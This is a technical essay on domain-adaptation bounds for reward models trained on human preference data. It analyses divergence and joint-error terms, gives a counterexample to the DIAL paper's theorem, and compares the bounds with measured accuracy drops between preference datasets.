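Suppose a class consists of two reward functions, one that always favors the longer response and one that always favors the more correct response. In the source, the longer response is usually the more correct one, and the two functions disagree on 10% of pairs. The target has many padded wrong answers, and the functions disagree on 60% of pairs. The disagreement rates differ by 0.5, so $d = 2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$, which adds 0.5 to the bound. A larger class that includes both functions has a $d$ of at least 1.0, because adding functions cannot lower the maximum.

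Now suppose that the judges in both datasets always choose the more correct response. The correctness function makes no errors in either dataset, so $\lambda = 0$. The length function has a source error of 10%, so the bound limits its target error to 10% + 50% = 60%, which equals its actual target error. The correctness function has a bound of 0% + 50% = 50%, no better than guessing, although its actual target error is zero. The bound adds the same 50 points for both functions because $d$ depends on the class and the two comparison distributions, not on which function training produced.

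This allowance grows with the flexibility of the class. Suppose the source and target have no prompts in common, and the class contains two functions that give identical scores on source prompts and scores of opposite sign on target prompts. These functions agree on every source pair and disagree on every target pair. Then $\tfrac12 d = 1$, and the bound permits a target error of 100% whatever the source error. The class for a reward model with billions of trainable parameters may well come close to this.

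Restricting the hypothesis class lowers $d$ but tends to raise $\lambda$, because a less flexible model fits the labels less well. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how $d$ depends on the class with an example in which source and target points are mixed together. Nonlinear classifiers can separate the two samples but linear ones can't, so the divergence between the same samples is very different under the two classes.

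### Why the joint error cannot be dropped

If two datasets contain the same pairs with reversed labels, any two reward functions disagree equally often on both, so $d = 0$. A model that is right about a pair under one set of labels is wrong under the other, so every model's two errors add up to 100% and $\lambda = 1$. A model with 10% source error therefore has 90% target error. The full bound for that model is 110%, which is true but useless. Without $\lambda$ the bound would be 10%, which is 80 points below the actual error. If the labels conflict on only a share $c$ of the pairs, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, $\lambda$ is at least $c$.

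Some applied work omits the term. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), which trains vision-language models on geometry problems to improve their spatial reasoning, omits it on the expectation that bigger models and better training will produce one model with negligible error on both tasks. That may be reasonable when both tasks have objectively right answers, but it doesn't carry over to preferences, because one scoring function can't agree with two opposite verdicts on the same pair, however large the model is.

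A better learning algorithm can't remove the need for small $d$ and small $\lambda$ either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves, under mild conditions on the class, that covariate shift with only one of the two small doesn't guarantee success. In either case, for any algorithm that receives labeled source examples and unlabeled target examples, and for any sample sizes, some labeling of the target gives an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. A small $d$ and a small $\lambda$ together are enough, even without assuming covariate shift.

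In their simplest example, source points lie on a line at odd multiples of a small number $\xi$ and have label 0, while target points lie at even multiples and have label 1. The models are thresholds, which predict 1 below some value and 0 above it. Source and target points alternate, so every interval contains nearly equal shares of the two datasets, and the divergence is only $\xi$. But $\lambda$ is $1-\xi$, and the best source model is wrong on almost the whole target. Covariate shift still holds, because no point occurs in both datasets, so none changes its label.

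The proof works for preference pairs too. Two panels of judges could agree on all source pairs and give opposite verdicts on all target pairs. An algorithm without target preferences would receive the same data in either case, so it couldn't tell which panel will judge the target. Any model's error rates on the target pairs under the two panels add up to 100%, so under at least one panel the model does no better than guessing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this argument, which is that source labels carry no information about regions where the source has zero probability.

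Public preference datasets mostly share no pairs, so covariate shift can formally hold between them even if their judges would disagree. The theorems describe the worst case, however. In the matrix by Le and colleagues, every gold-trained Llama model scored above 60% on every target in its category, so actual judges behave more predictably than the panels in the proof. The bound has no term for that regularity, or for what the base model learned about people's preferences from other text.

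### Counting label noise once

Noisy labels inflate the bound even without any shift. Suppose source and target have the same pairs and the same labeling rule, and the favored response in every pair wins 80% of the time. A model that always picks the favored response has 20% error on both datasets, the lowest possible. If the class includes this model, $\lambda = 40\%$ and the bound on its target error is 20% + 0% + 40% = 60%, three times the true value.

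Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, avoid this by comparing models with other models wherever possible. Let $r_S$ and $r_T$ be the functions in the class with the lowest source error and the lowest target error. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(r) \le \varepsilon_T(r_T) + \mathrm{dis}_S(r,r_S) + \mathrm{dis}_S(r_S,r_T) + \tfrac12 d$$

The derivation follows the same steps as before. The target error of $r$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(r_T) + \mathrm{dis}_T(r,r_T)$. Measuring the disagreement on the source instead of the target adds at most $\tfrac12 d$, and the triangle inequality then bounds the source disagreement by the sum of the two terms with $r_S$. In the noisy example, $r$, $r_S$ and $r_T$ are the same function, so the bound is 20% + 0% + 0% + 0%, which equals the true error. Judges' verdicts enter the bound directly only through $\varepsilon_T(r_T)$. The other terms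 compare the choices of two models, which contain no random noise.

Mansour and colleagues define the distance, called the discrepancy, for any bounded loss, and prove the bound for losses that are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. For error rates, the discrepancy equals $\tfrac12 d$. The log loss used to train reward models isn't symmetric, so the bound applies to pairwise accuracy but not to the training loss.

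Moving $\varepsilon_T(r_T)$ to the left turns the result into a limit on the target-relative gap:

$$\varepsilon_T(r) - \varepsilon_T(r_T) \le \mathrm{dis}_S(r,r_S) + \mathrm{dis}_S(r_S,r_T) + \tfrac12 d$$

The reference here is the best possible target model in the class. A real target-trained model from that class can do no better, so the measured gap also stays within the limit. This bound also accounts for conflicting labels, since reversing the labels makes $r_S$ and $r_T$ disagree on every pair and raises the limit to 100 points.

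The discrepancy bound isn't always smaller than the bound with $\lambda$. For example, suppose the labels are noise-free and the class contains only two functions, $r_S$ and $r_T$. The first, $r_S$, makes no source errors and 1% target errors, while $r_T$ makes 30% source errors and no target errors. They disagree on 30% of source pairs and 1% of target pairs, so $\tfrac12 d$ is 29 points. For $r_S$, the bound with $\lambda$ is 0% + 29% + 1% = 30%, and the discrepancy bound is 0% + 0% + 30% + 29% = 59%. The discrepancy bound has the advantage when labels are noisy, as they are in most preference datasets.

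### What unlabeled target pairs can reveal

The terms of the two bounds need different data:

| Term | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Source error $\varepsilon_S(r)$ | Source preferences |
| Distance of the model from the best source model, $\mathrm{dis}_S(r,r_S)$ | Source preferences |
| Divergence $d$ | Source and target pairs, without preferences |
| Joint error $\lambda$ | Source and target preferences |
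| Disagreement of the best models, $\mathrm{dis}_S(r_S,r_T)$ | Source and target preferences |
| Lowest target error $\varepsilon_T(r_T)$ | Target preferences |

To estimate $d$, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues turn the problem into a guessing game. Mix equal numbers of source and target pairs, and look for the classifier that best tells which dataset a pair came from. If its error rate is $e$, then

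$$\hat d = 2(1-2e)$$

The formula gives 0 for a classifier that only guesses and 2 for a perfect one. It yields $d$ only if the classifier labels a pair "target" when two reward functions disagree on it and "source" when they agree, or the reverse. In the earlier example, classifying pairs by whether length and correctness disagree mislabels 10% of source pairs and 40% of target pairs, so the average error is 25% and $\hat d$ is 1.0, as before. An ordinary text classifier can also use features that don't affect any reward function's choice, such as prompt formatting, and so overstate $d$. Finding the best classifier exactly is computationally intractable for most classes, so researchers approximate it.

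Samples also add uncertainty. With $m$ unlabeled pairs from each dataset, the theorem holds with probability $1-\delta$ once the bound includes the extra term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Consider a modest case in which training adjusts only a final linear layer on 4,096 fixed features, so that $V = 4{,}096$. With 100,000 pairs from each dataset and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 4.0, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take around 260 million pairs from each dataset. The actual sampling error is probably far smaller, but then the estimate of $d$ is an empirical measurement without a useful guarantee.

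Unlabeled pairs alone are not enough to estimate $\lambda$, however many there are. This weakness is common. Redko and colleagues list 24 groups of bounds and mark 16 of them as containing a term that can't be estimated. Target preferences would provide the missing information, but anyone who has them can measure the target error directly. A random sample of 1,000 labeled pairs gives the accuracy of a fixed model with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. With such data, the bound can still help explain a loss of accuracy by separating a change in the comparisons from a conflict in the labels.

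A reward model can also be trained on a mixture of source and target preference pairs. Redko and colleagues restate a result from the original theory that, with such a mixture, source data stop helping once there are roughly $V/A^2$ labeled target examples, where $A$ is $\tfrac12 d + \lambda$ plus sampling terms. If $V$ is 4,096 and $A$ is 0.5, the threshold is about 16,000 target pairs. The threshold comes from minimizing an upper bound, so it is a rough guide and not a prediction for a particular reward model.

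#### Testing one particular model

A newer approach fixes the model under test instead of taking the maximum over all pairs of functions. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) restates a bound by Rosenfeld and Garg from 2023, in which a second model, the critic, learns to agree with the tested model $r$ on the source and disagree with it on the target. For a critic $r'$, the quantity to maximize is

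$$\mathrm{dis}_T(r,r') - \mathrm{dis}_S(r,r')$$

If the same deterministic labeling rule holds in both datasets, substituting it for $r'$ gives exactly the source-relative drop. So if the critic's difference is at least as large as the true rule's, source error plus the critic's difference is a valid bound, apart from sampling error. This bound can be much tighter than one that uses $d$, which allows for the worst choice of both functions.

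The bound relies on an assumption about the true labels that unlabeled data can't confirm. This assumption sometimes failed in the paper's experiments, and when it fails, the bound can be false. It certainly fails when the source and target contain identical pairs with reversed labels, where every critic achieves a difference of zero. *ODD* (2025), which refines the method for overlapping source and target distributions, still describes a high $\lambda$ as a sign that no source-trained model can be expected to do well on the target.

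Another response is testable learning with distribution shift. As *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it, the learner must either output a model with low target error or reject the unlabeled target sample. The learner can reject a sample because its pairs look unlike the training pairs, but not because its judges would vote differently, since the sample doesn't include their votes.

### Recent bounds for reward models and bandits

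Several recent bounds apply directly to rewards, and most avoid $\lambda$ by assuming that source and target share one true reward. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) makes this assumption and replaces $d$ with the Wasserstein distance. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) bounds the estimation error of reward models trained on weighted pairs.

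*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) addresses the shift that RLHF itself causes. The target is the distribution of responses from the language model being trained, and the bound limits the difference between that model's expected learned reward and its expected true reward. It multiplies the reward model's error on its own training distribution by a coefficient based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, whereas $d$ adds a fixed amount. The bound requires the reward model's training distribution to give positive probability to every response the language model might produce.

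A similar argument for preference pairs shows where multiplication helps. If the labeling rule is the same in both datasets, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\varepsilon_T(r) \le \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon_S(r)}$$

With a source error of 1% and $\chi^2 = 3$, the target error is at most 20%. But with a source error of 25%, which is common for preference data, the bound is 50% even without distribution shift ($\chi^2 = 0$). Label noise makes this bound uninformative too.

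The closest relative of the original bound is for contextual bandits, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several actions and observes the reward of that action only. Wang, Huo and Wang (2024), in *Towards Domain Adaptive Neural Contextual Bandits*, study an algorithm that gets feedback in a cheap source domain, such as experiments on mice, and has to choose well in an expensive target domain, such as treatment of humans. They measure regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best action. Their divergence has the same form as $d$ but uses the average absolute difference between two reward predictions in place of the rate of disagreement. Over $N$ rounds, the limit on target regret is

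$$R_S + 2\varepsilon_S(h) + N\,\hat d + \psi + C + \text{predicted rewards}$$

where $R_S$ is the source regret, $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the total prediction error on the source, $\psi$ is the counterpart of $\lambda$, and $C$ collects small constants. The last term adds up the sizes of the model's predicted rewards on the target and, for rounds with a wrong choice, on the source.

Wang, Huo and Wang conclude that target regret grows more slowly than $N$ because source regret does, but their bound doesn't support this. The term $N\hat d$ grows in proportion to $N$ unless the divergence shrinks to zero, and they treat $\psi$ as a constant even though they define it as a sum of errors over all $N$ rounds. The sum of predicted rewards can also grow in proportion to $N$. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, so average regret can't exceed 1 per round, and a model that predicts a reward of 0.8 in every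 target round adds 0.8 per round to the bound. In the experiments, their method beat the other bandit algorithms, with a mean target accuracy of 60% on handwritten digits against 38% for the best alternative.

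## Does training a reward model to ignore the domain improve transfer?

The bounds for preference pairs treat the distance between source and target as fixed. But a reward model computes its scores from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, and training can change these embeddings. If source and target texts have similar embeddings, which researchers call domain-invariant, the distance between the two datasets is small, and a scoring rule learned from source preferences may also work on the target.

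David Wu and Sanjiban Choudhury of Cornell University apply this idea to reward models in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. Their method, DIAL, needs preference labels from the source domain but only unlabeled prompts and responses from the target domain.

### How DIAL works

DIAL tries to shrink the Wasserstein distance between source and target embeddings. This distance is the lowest average cost of moving one distribution onto another, when moving a point costs as much as the distance it travels:

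$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\big[\rho(u,v)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance between two points, and $\pi$ ranges over all ways of matching the points of $P$ with those of $Q$. Suppose the source points lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the target points at 3 and 4, each with probability one half. Each point moves 3 units, so the distance is 3. If the target points were at 0.1 and 1.1, the distance would be 0.1. Total variation would be at its maximum in both cases because the source and target have no points in common.

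Searching over all matchings is impractical for a neural network's embeddings, so DIAL relies on an equivalent formula:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f]$$

The supremum is over 1-Lipschitz functions, which change by at most 1 per unit of distance. In the example, $f(u) = -u$ averages −0.5 on the source and −3.5 on the target, so the difference is again 3.

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, turned this formula into a training method for classifiers, which DIAL adapts. The reward model is Gemma-2B with two additional heads. The reward head is a single linear layer that turns an embedding of 2,048 numbers into a score. The critic head is a small network that serves as $f$. Training repeats four steps:

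1. Draw a small batch of labeled source pairs and unlabeled target pairs, usually four or eight of each.
2. Update the critic three times to widen the difference between its average output on source embeddings and on target embeddings. A penalty keeps its slope close to 1.
3. Update the reward head to reduce the log loss on the source pairs.
4. Update the language model to reduce the log loss plus a small multiple of the critic's difference.

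With $\phi$ for the embedding, the whole objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,r}\Big\{L_{\text{pref}}(\phi,r) + \alpha\,\max_f\big[\mathbb{E}_S f(\phi) - \mathbb{E}_T f(\phi) - \gamma\,(\lVert\nabla f\rVert - 1)^2\big]\Big\}$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the log loss on source preferences. Wu and Choudhury set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and $\gamma$ to 1. The critic and the language model work against each other, since the critic's updates bring out differences between the domains and the language model's updates remove them.

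Earlier methods used a classifier that predicts which domain an example came from. Shen and colleagues argue that once this classifier separates the domains perfectly, it gives the language model almost nothing to learn from, whereas the Wasserstein distance still gives a direction in which to move the embeddings. They tested both methods by transferring a sentiment classifier between Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Average accuracy on the target domain was 77.8% with source training alone, 80.7% with the domain classifier and 82.4% with the Wasserstein distance. They report each method's best result from a search over settings, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

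### Results in four settings

Wu and Choudhury compare DIAL with ordinary training on source preferences and with two baselines that add a text-prediction loss, one on source text and the other on unlabeled target text. They use an "oracle" trained on target preferences as the reference. The essay results are Spearman rank correlations with human scores, and the others are pairwise accuracies in percent. The baseline and oracle figures in the first two rows are averages calculated from the published results for each split, which have only two decimals.

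| Setting | Source only | With source text loss | With target text loss | DIAL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to other languages | 62.1 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Clean to noisy text | 67.1 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Ten labeled pairs to full dataset | 84.5 | 74.8 | 73.3 | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| Essay fragments to full essays | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The first setting uses SHP pairs from three Reddit forums, with the English text as the source and a machine translation into Korean, Thai or Chinese as the target. DIAL improved on source-only training in eight of the nine forum-language combinations. The exception was the Chinese version of "Explain Like I'm Five", where accuracy fell from 68% to 67%. On average, DIAL eliminated the target-relative gap of about four points. A second oracle, trained on both source and target preferences, reached about 68%,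 so target labels still had some value.

In the second setting, the target is the original Reddit text, with its slang and spelling errors, and the source is the same text after Gemma 2 rewrote it in highly formal language. The gap was nearly six points, and DIAL closed just over half of it.

These two experiments change the text but keep the original labels. Each Korean pair is labeled with the votes Reddit users cast on the English version, rather than by Korean readers, so there is no second group of judges to disagree with the first. The source and target training sets also appear to contain the same pairs in two forms. If so, each target response has a counterpart in the source with the same label, which makes alignment much safer than it would be between HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF.

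The third setting has almost no domain shift, and the main difficulty is the lack of labels. The source is ten labeled pairs from CValues, a safety dataset that the team translated from Chinese into English, and the target is 130,000 unlabeled pairs from the same dataset. Accuracy rose by about ten points for two of the three random samples of ten pairs. For the third, it rose from 82.0% to 85.2%, with a standard error of more than four points.

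Only the essay experiment uses source and target texts that people scored separately, which makes it the most like transfer between independent preference datasets. The source consists of fragments of student arguments, roughly 10 to 100 words long, and the target consists of full essays of 200 to 600 words. DIAL raised the Spearman correlation from 0.508 to 0.556, which closed about one seventh of the gap to the oracle's 0.855, the smallest share in any of the experiments. Both text-prediction baselines did slightly better, although the differences are well within the standard errors. On Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, DIAL did slightly better than they did (0.577 against 0.567).

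Wu and Choudhury also ran two smaller tests. In one, the reward model has to choose the odd one out from five foods. In the source questions, four of the foods always come from the same category, such as fruit, and the fifth comes from another. A model can get all of these right by learning to pick whatever isn't fruit, but that rule is useless when the main category changes. On new categories, source-only training averaged 31.8% accuracy and DIAL averaged 55.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. DIAL did better in all 20 combinations of source and target category.

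The other test used RLHF to train a language model on 227 prompts that it should either answer or refuse. Many were borderline cases, such as how to "kill" a Python process. After each pass through the prompts, the team adapted the reward model to the language model's newest responses, using them as an unlabeled target. The language model improved faster and did better on a held-out evaluation set than it did with a fixed reward model.

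*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) also adapts preference training to unlabeled target domains, but it uses fine-tuning on the target domain and artificial preference labels instead of domain-invariant embeddings.

### The theorem behind DIAL

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound on target error. They define the error as the average probability that the reward model gives to the wrong response:

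$$\varepsilon_D(r) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big)\big]$$

Here $y^+$ is the response with the higher true reward, and source and target share the same true reward function. Suppose $r$ is $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that its score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between two prompt–response combinations. The theorem then states that

$$\varepsilon_T(r) \le \varepsilon_S(r) + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T)$$

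where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are the distributions of single responses together with their prompts. The bound has no joint error, so estimating it takes no target preferences. If the theorem were true, matching the two distributions of single responses would guarantee that target error is no higher than source error.

#### A counterexample with four responses

The theorem is false, and one prompt with four responses is enough to show it:

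| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Learned reward | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Half of the source pairs are a with c, and half are b with d. In each pair, the response with the higher true reward also has the higher learned reward, by two points, so the source error is $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$.

The target dataset compares a with b and c with d, again equally often. The learned reward favors the wrong response by one point in both pairs, so the error is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ and pairwise accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. Yet each response makes up a quarter of the responses in both datasets, so $W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T) = 0$ and the theorem would limit the target error to 0.119.

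The proof goes wrong when it reduces pairs to single responses. It replaces the error on a pair with each response's average error over its opponents, and then treats that average as the same function in both datasets. But the function differs because the opponents differ. When a wins, it has beaten c in the source, where the error is 0.119, and b in the target, where the error is 0.731. The dual formula for the Wasserstein distance doesn't apply here because it compares the averages of a single function under two distributions.

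#### A bound that does hold

To repair the bound, keep each pair together. Let $P_S$ and $P_T$ be the distributions of ordered triplets $(x,y^+,y^-)$, made up of prompt, winner and loser. The distance between two triplets is the distance between the winners plus the distance between the losers, each taken together with its prompt. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the error on a triplet changes by at most $K/4$ per unit of this distance, and the dual formula gives

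$$\varepsilon_T(r) \le \varepsilon_S(r) + \tfrac{K}{4}\,W_1(P_S,P_T)$$

The paper's derivation gives a constant of $K/4$, so its stated constant of $K/2$ is twice as large as necessary. In the counterexample, if the distance between two responses is the difference between their learned rewards, then $K = 1$ and every source triplet is 3 units from every target triplet. The repaired bound is 0.119 + 0.75 = 0.869, which is above the actual error of 0.731. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) proves a general bound of the same form for Lipschitz losses.

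With this repair, computing the distance requires target labels, because you can't put the winner first in a target triplet without knowing which response won.

A bound can use unlabeled target pairs for its distance if it includes a joint error again. Shen and colleagues prove such a bound for classifiers of single inputs, and treating a whole comparison as the input gives

$$\varepsilon_T(r) \le \varepsilon_S(r) + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(Q_S,Q_T) + \lambda$$

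where $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ are the distributions of prompts with two responses in random order, and $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target errors, as defined above, for any $K$-Lipschitz reward function. A critic that received both responses together could estimate this distance. In the counterexample, it would detect that the source and target contain different comparisons, which no critic of single responses can do. The joint error $\lambda$ would still be unknown without target preferences.

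There is no sign of a published correction. Neither the method's project page, *DIAL*, nor the ICLR 2025 workshop listing mentions one, and both give the same headline results as the original version of January 1, 2025. The error in the proof doesn't affect the measured accuracies, but it leaves DIAL without a guarantee for other datasets.

### How alignment can fail

Wu and Choudhury describe a possible failure on the odd-one-out task. The correct answer is a vegetable among fruits in the source data and a fruit among vegetables in the target data. The model could align the embeddings and do well on the source while learning the rule "not fruit", which is always wrong on the target. If training uses one correct and one incorrect answer per question, fruits and vegetables are equally common among the answers in both datasets, so an embedding that records only the type of food is already domain-invariant.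 Wu and Choudhury suggest more varied target data as a remedy.

The same failure is possible even when a perfect classifier for both domains exists. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives an example with points on a line. Source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain.

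Moving the source points up by 1 and the target points down by 1 spreads both sets evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, so the distance between them is zero. But label 1 belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Any classifier that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. Alignment has raised the joint error from 0 to 1, and reducing the source error now increases the target error.

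#### An upper bound with the labeling rules in it

Zhao and colleagues offer a bound that shows this conflict explicitly. Write $f_S$ and $f_T$ for the two labeling rules. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tilde d + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}$$

where $\tilde d$ is a divergence similar to the one in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues. For preference pairs, the last term is the average difference between the probabilities that the two groups of judges would favor the first response. It is zero under covariate shift, but the labeling rules have to be compared after the embedding has done its work. In the example with points on a line, the term is 1 once the two domains are aligned.

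The theorem is stated for any class of classifiers, but its bound can fail unless the class contains the labeling rules of both domains. In the earlier example, source points lie at odd multiples of $\xi$ and target points at even multiples, and one labeling rule covers both domains. A threshold classifier that always predicts 0 has no source error and a target error of 100%, while $\tilde d$ is close to zero, so the bound fails. A class of reward functions may not meet the condition on preference data, because no reward function can reproduce cyclic preferences.

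#### Why the lower bound is zero for preference pairs

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the sum of the two errors. Let $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ be the distributions of labels in the source and target, let $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ be the distributions of embeddings, and let $d_{JS}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure between 0 and 1. If the labels are at least as far apart as the embeddings, then

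$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2$$

The conflict comes from how often a classifier predicts each label. Suppose 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples have label 1. If the embeddings have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier based on them predicts 1 equally often in both, so its error rates in the two domains add up to at least 40%. The formula gives a weaker lower bound of about 7%, but it also applies when the embeddings are only partly aligned. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods based on invariant representations are "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

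This objection doesn't apply to preference pairs, where the label records whether the first response won. If the responses appear in random order, the first one wins half the time in every dataset, whatever the judges prefer. The two label distributions are therefore identical, and the lower bound is zero.

However, errors can be large even when the lower bound is zero. Zhao and colleagues point out that their formula also gives zero for the example of points on a line, where the labels are evenly split in both domains and the source and target errors still add up to 100%. For preference pairs, aligning the domains could reverse every prediction in the target domain without changing the share of pairs in which the first response wins.

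Perfectly aligned embeddings would give individual source and target responses the same distribution of scores, because the reward head computes its score from the embedding alone. In the RLHF experiment, the target responses should get better as training proceeds. With perfect alignment, the scores would not show that improvement, though they could still rank two responses to the same prompt correctly. DIAL gives the distance a small weight, so its embeddings are probably far from perfectly aligned.

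#### Too much alignment

It is also hard to know when to stop training. Zhao and colleagues transferred digit classifiers between three image collections using the older method with a domain classifier. Target accuracy peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. Source accuracy therefore can't be used to choose the stopping point, and finding the peak requires target labels. The digits occur with different frequencies in the three collections, so the lower bound applies to this experiment.

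Adaptation can also do worse than no adaptation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives an example in which an adversarially aligned classifier is less accurate than guessing on a target where ordinary source training works. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives further cases in which source-only training does better, and argues that full invariance is too strict a requirement when source and target partly overlap. Removing every difference between the domains also leaves the model fewer features for predicting the labels.

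Some of those features should affect the reward model's judgment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness, which readers value more in a summary than in creative writing. The type of task changes which response is better here, so the reward model needs that information. Hiding it would do no harm if it only shifted every score equally. They do use an adversarial head to hide the type of prompt, but their concern there is that users with different goals also write different prompts. Similarly, when one response is a short refusal, a reward model whose embedding no longer distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones can't choose correctly for both.

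## Do divergence bounds predict the size or the order of the measured drops?

If the distance between two datasets governs how well a reward model transfers, bounds built on that distance should be related to the measured losses. They might come close to the actual error rates, or they might be too high everywhere but still rank the transfers correctly. No published study appears to have checked either possibility for reward models, so the comparisons below are calculated from the accuracies that Le and colleagues report for their gold-trained models, mainly the Llama ones.

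### The bound with the divergence set to zero

The bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues is the source error plus the joint error $\lambda$ and half the divergence $d$. Nobody has published $d$ for these datasets, but setting it to zero gives the bound's lowest possible value.

The model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on the helpful part of HH-RLHF has a source error of 20.7%. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of errors that any single model can have on the two datasets, so it is at least the sum of the lowest possible errors on each. If the models trained on each dataset are close to the best possible, $\lambda$ is at least about 21% + 27% = 48%. The bound is then at least about 69%, even without the divergence term. The model's actual error is 39%, and guessing has an error of 50%.

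The published accuracies also put an upper limit on $\lambda$, which can't exceed the sum of any actual model's errors on the two datasets. The model trained on HH-RLHF has errors of 27.4% and 32.2%, which add up to 59.6%. So $\lambda$ lies between 48% and 60%, and the bound starts between 69% and 80%.

The next table shows the same calculation for all twelve transfers, in percent. The estimate of $\lambda$ is the sum of each dataset's lowest error among the gold-trained Llama models.

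| Source → target | Source error | Low estimate of λ | Bound if d = 0 | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 → HH-RLHF, helpful | 20.7 | 48.0 | 68.7 | 39.0 |
| HelpSteer3 → UltraFeedback | 20.7 | 43.3 | 64.0 | 26.5 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful → HelpSteer3 | 27.4 | 48.0 | 75.4 | 32.2 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful → UltraFeedback | 27.4 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 28.5 |
| UltraFeedback → HelpSteer3 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 66.0 | 28.7 |
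| UltraFeedback → HH-RLHF, helpful | 22.7 | 50.0 | 72.7 | 35.3 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless → PKU-SafeRLHF | 27.5 | 31.0 | 58.4 | 7.4 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless → RAIL | 27.5 | 36.4 | 63.9 | 9.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → HH-RLHF, harmless | 10.7 | 31.0 | 41.7 | 35.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF → RAIL | 10.7 | 12.5 | 23.2 | 18.8 |
| RAIL → HH-RLHF, harmless | 8.9 | 36.4 | 45.3 | 29.8 |
| RAIL → PKU-SafeRLHF | 8.9 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 3.5 |

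Eight of the twelve values are above 50%. The other four all have PKU-SafeRLHF or RAIL as the source, where the models make few errors. Between those two datasets, the bound would be informative if the divergence were zero. But a divergence of 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 2, would raise all twelve bounds above 50%.

The bounds don't predict the order of the drops much better than their size. The rank correlation between these starting values and the actual errors is 0.50. Most of that comes from the difference between the two categories, since the helpfulness datasets are harder to predict. The correlation is 0.20 within helpfulness and 0.09 within harmlessness. The highest value in the table is for the transfer from HH-RLHF's helpful pairs to UltraFeedback, where accuracy dropped by only 1.2 points.

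The bound by Mansour and colleagues includes label noise only once and comes closer to the measured gaps. With zero divergence, it limits the target-relative gap to the share of source pairs on which the source-trained and target-trained models disagree, provided each is the best model for its dataset. The published tables don't include these disagreements, but the share must lie between the difference and the sum of the two models' error rates. On HelpSteer3, the two models in the first example have errors of 20.7% and 32.2%, so the limit is between 11.6 and 52.9 points. The measured gap is 11.7. From PKU-SafeRLHF to RAIL, similar reasoning gives a limit between 7.2 and 14.2 points, and the measured gap is 9.9. The bound could therefore be fairly tight before the divergence is added. Checking this would require only the models' predictions on each other's test sets.

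### What the proxy A-distance measures

Researchers usually estimate the divergence $d$ with the proxy A-distance. They train an ordinary classifier to tell the two datasets apart, measure its error rate $e$ on held-out text, and substitute $e$ into the earlier formula, $2(1-2e)$. This estimate can overstate $d$ because the classifier may rely on features that are irrelevant to a reward model.

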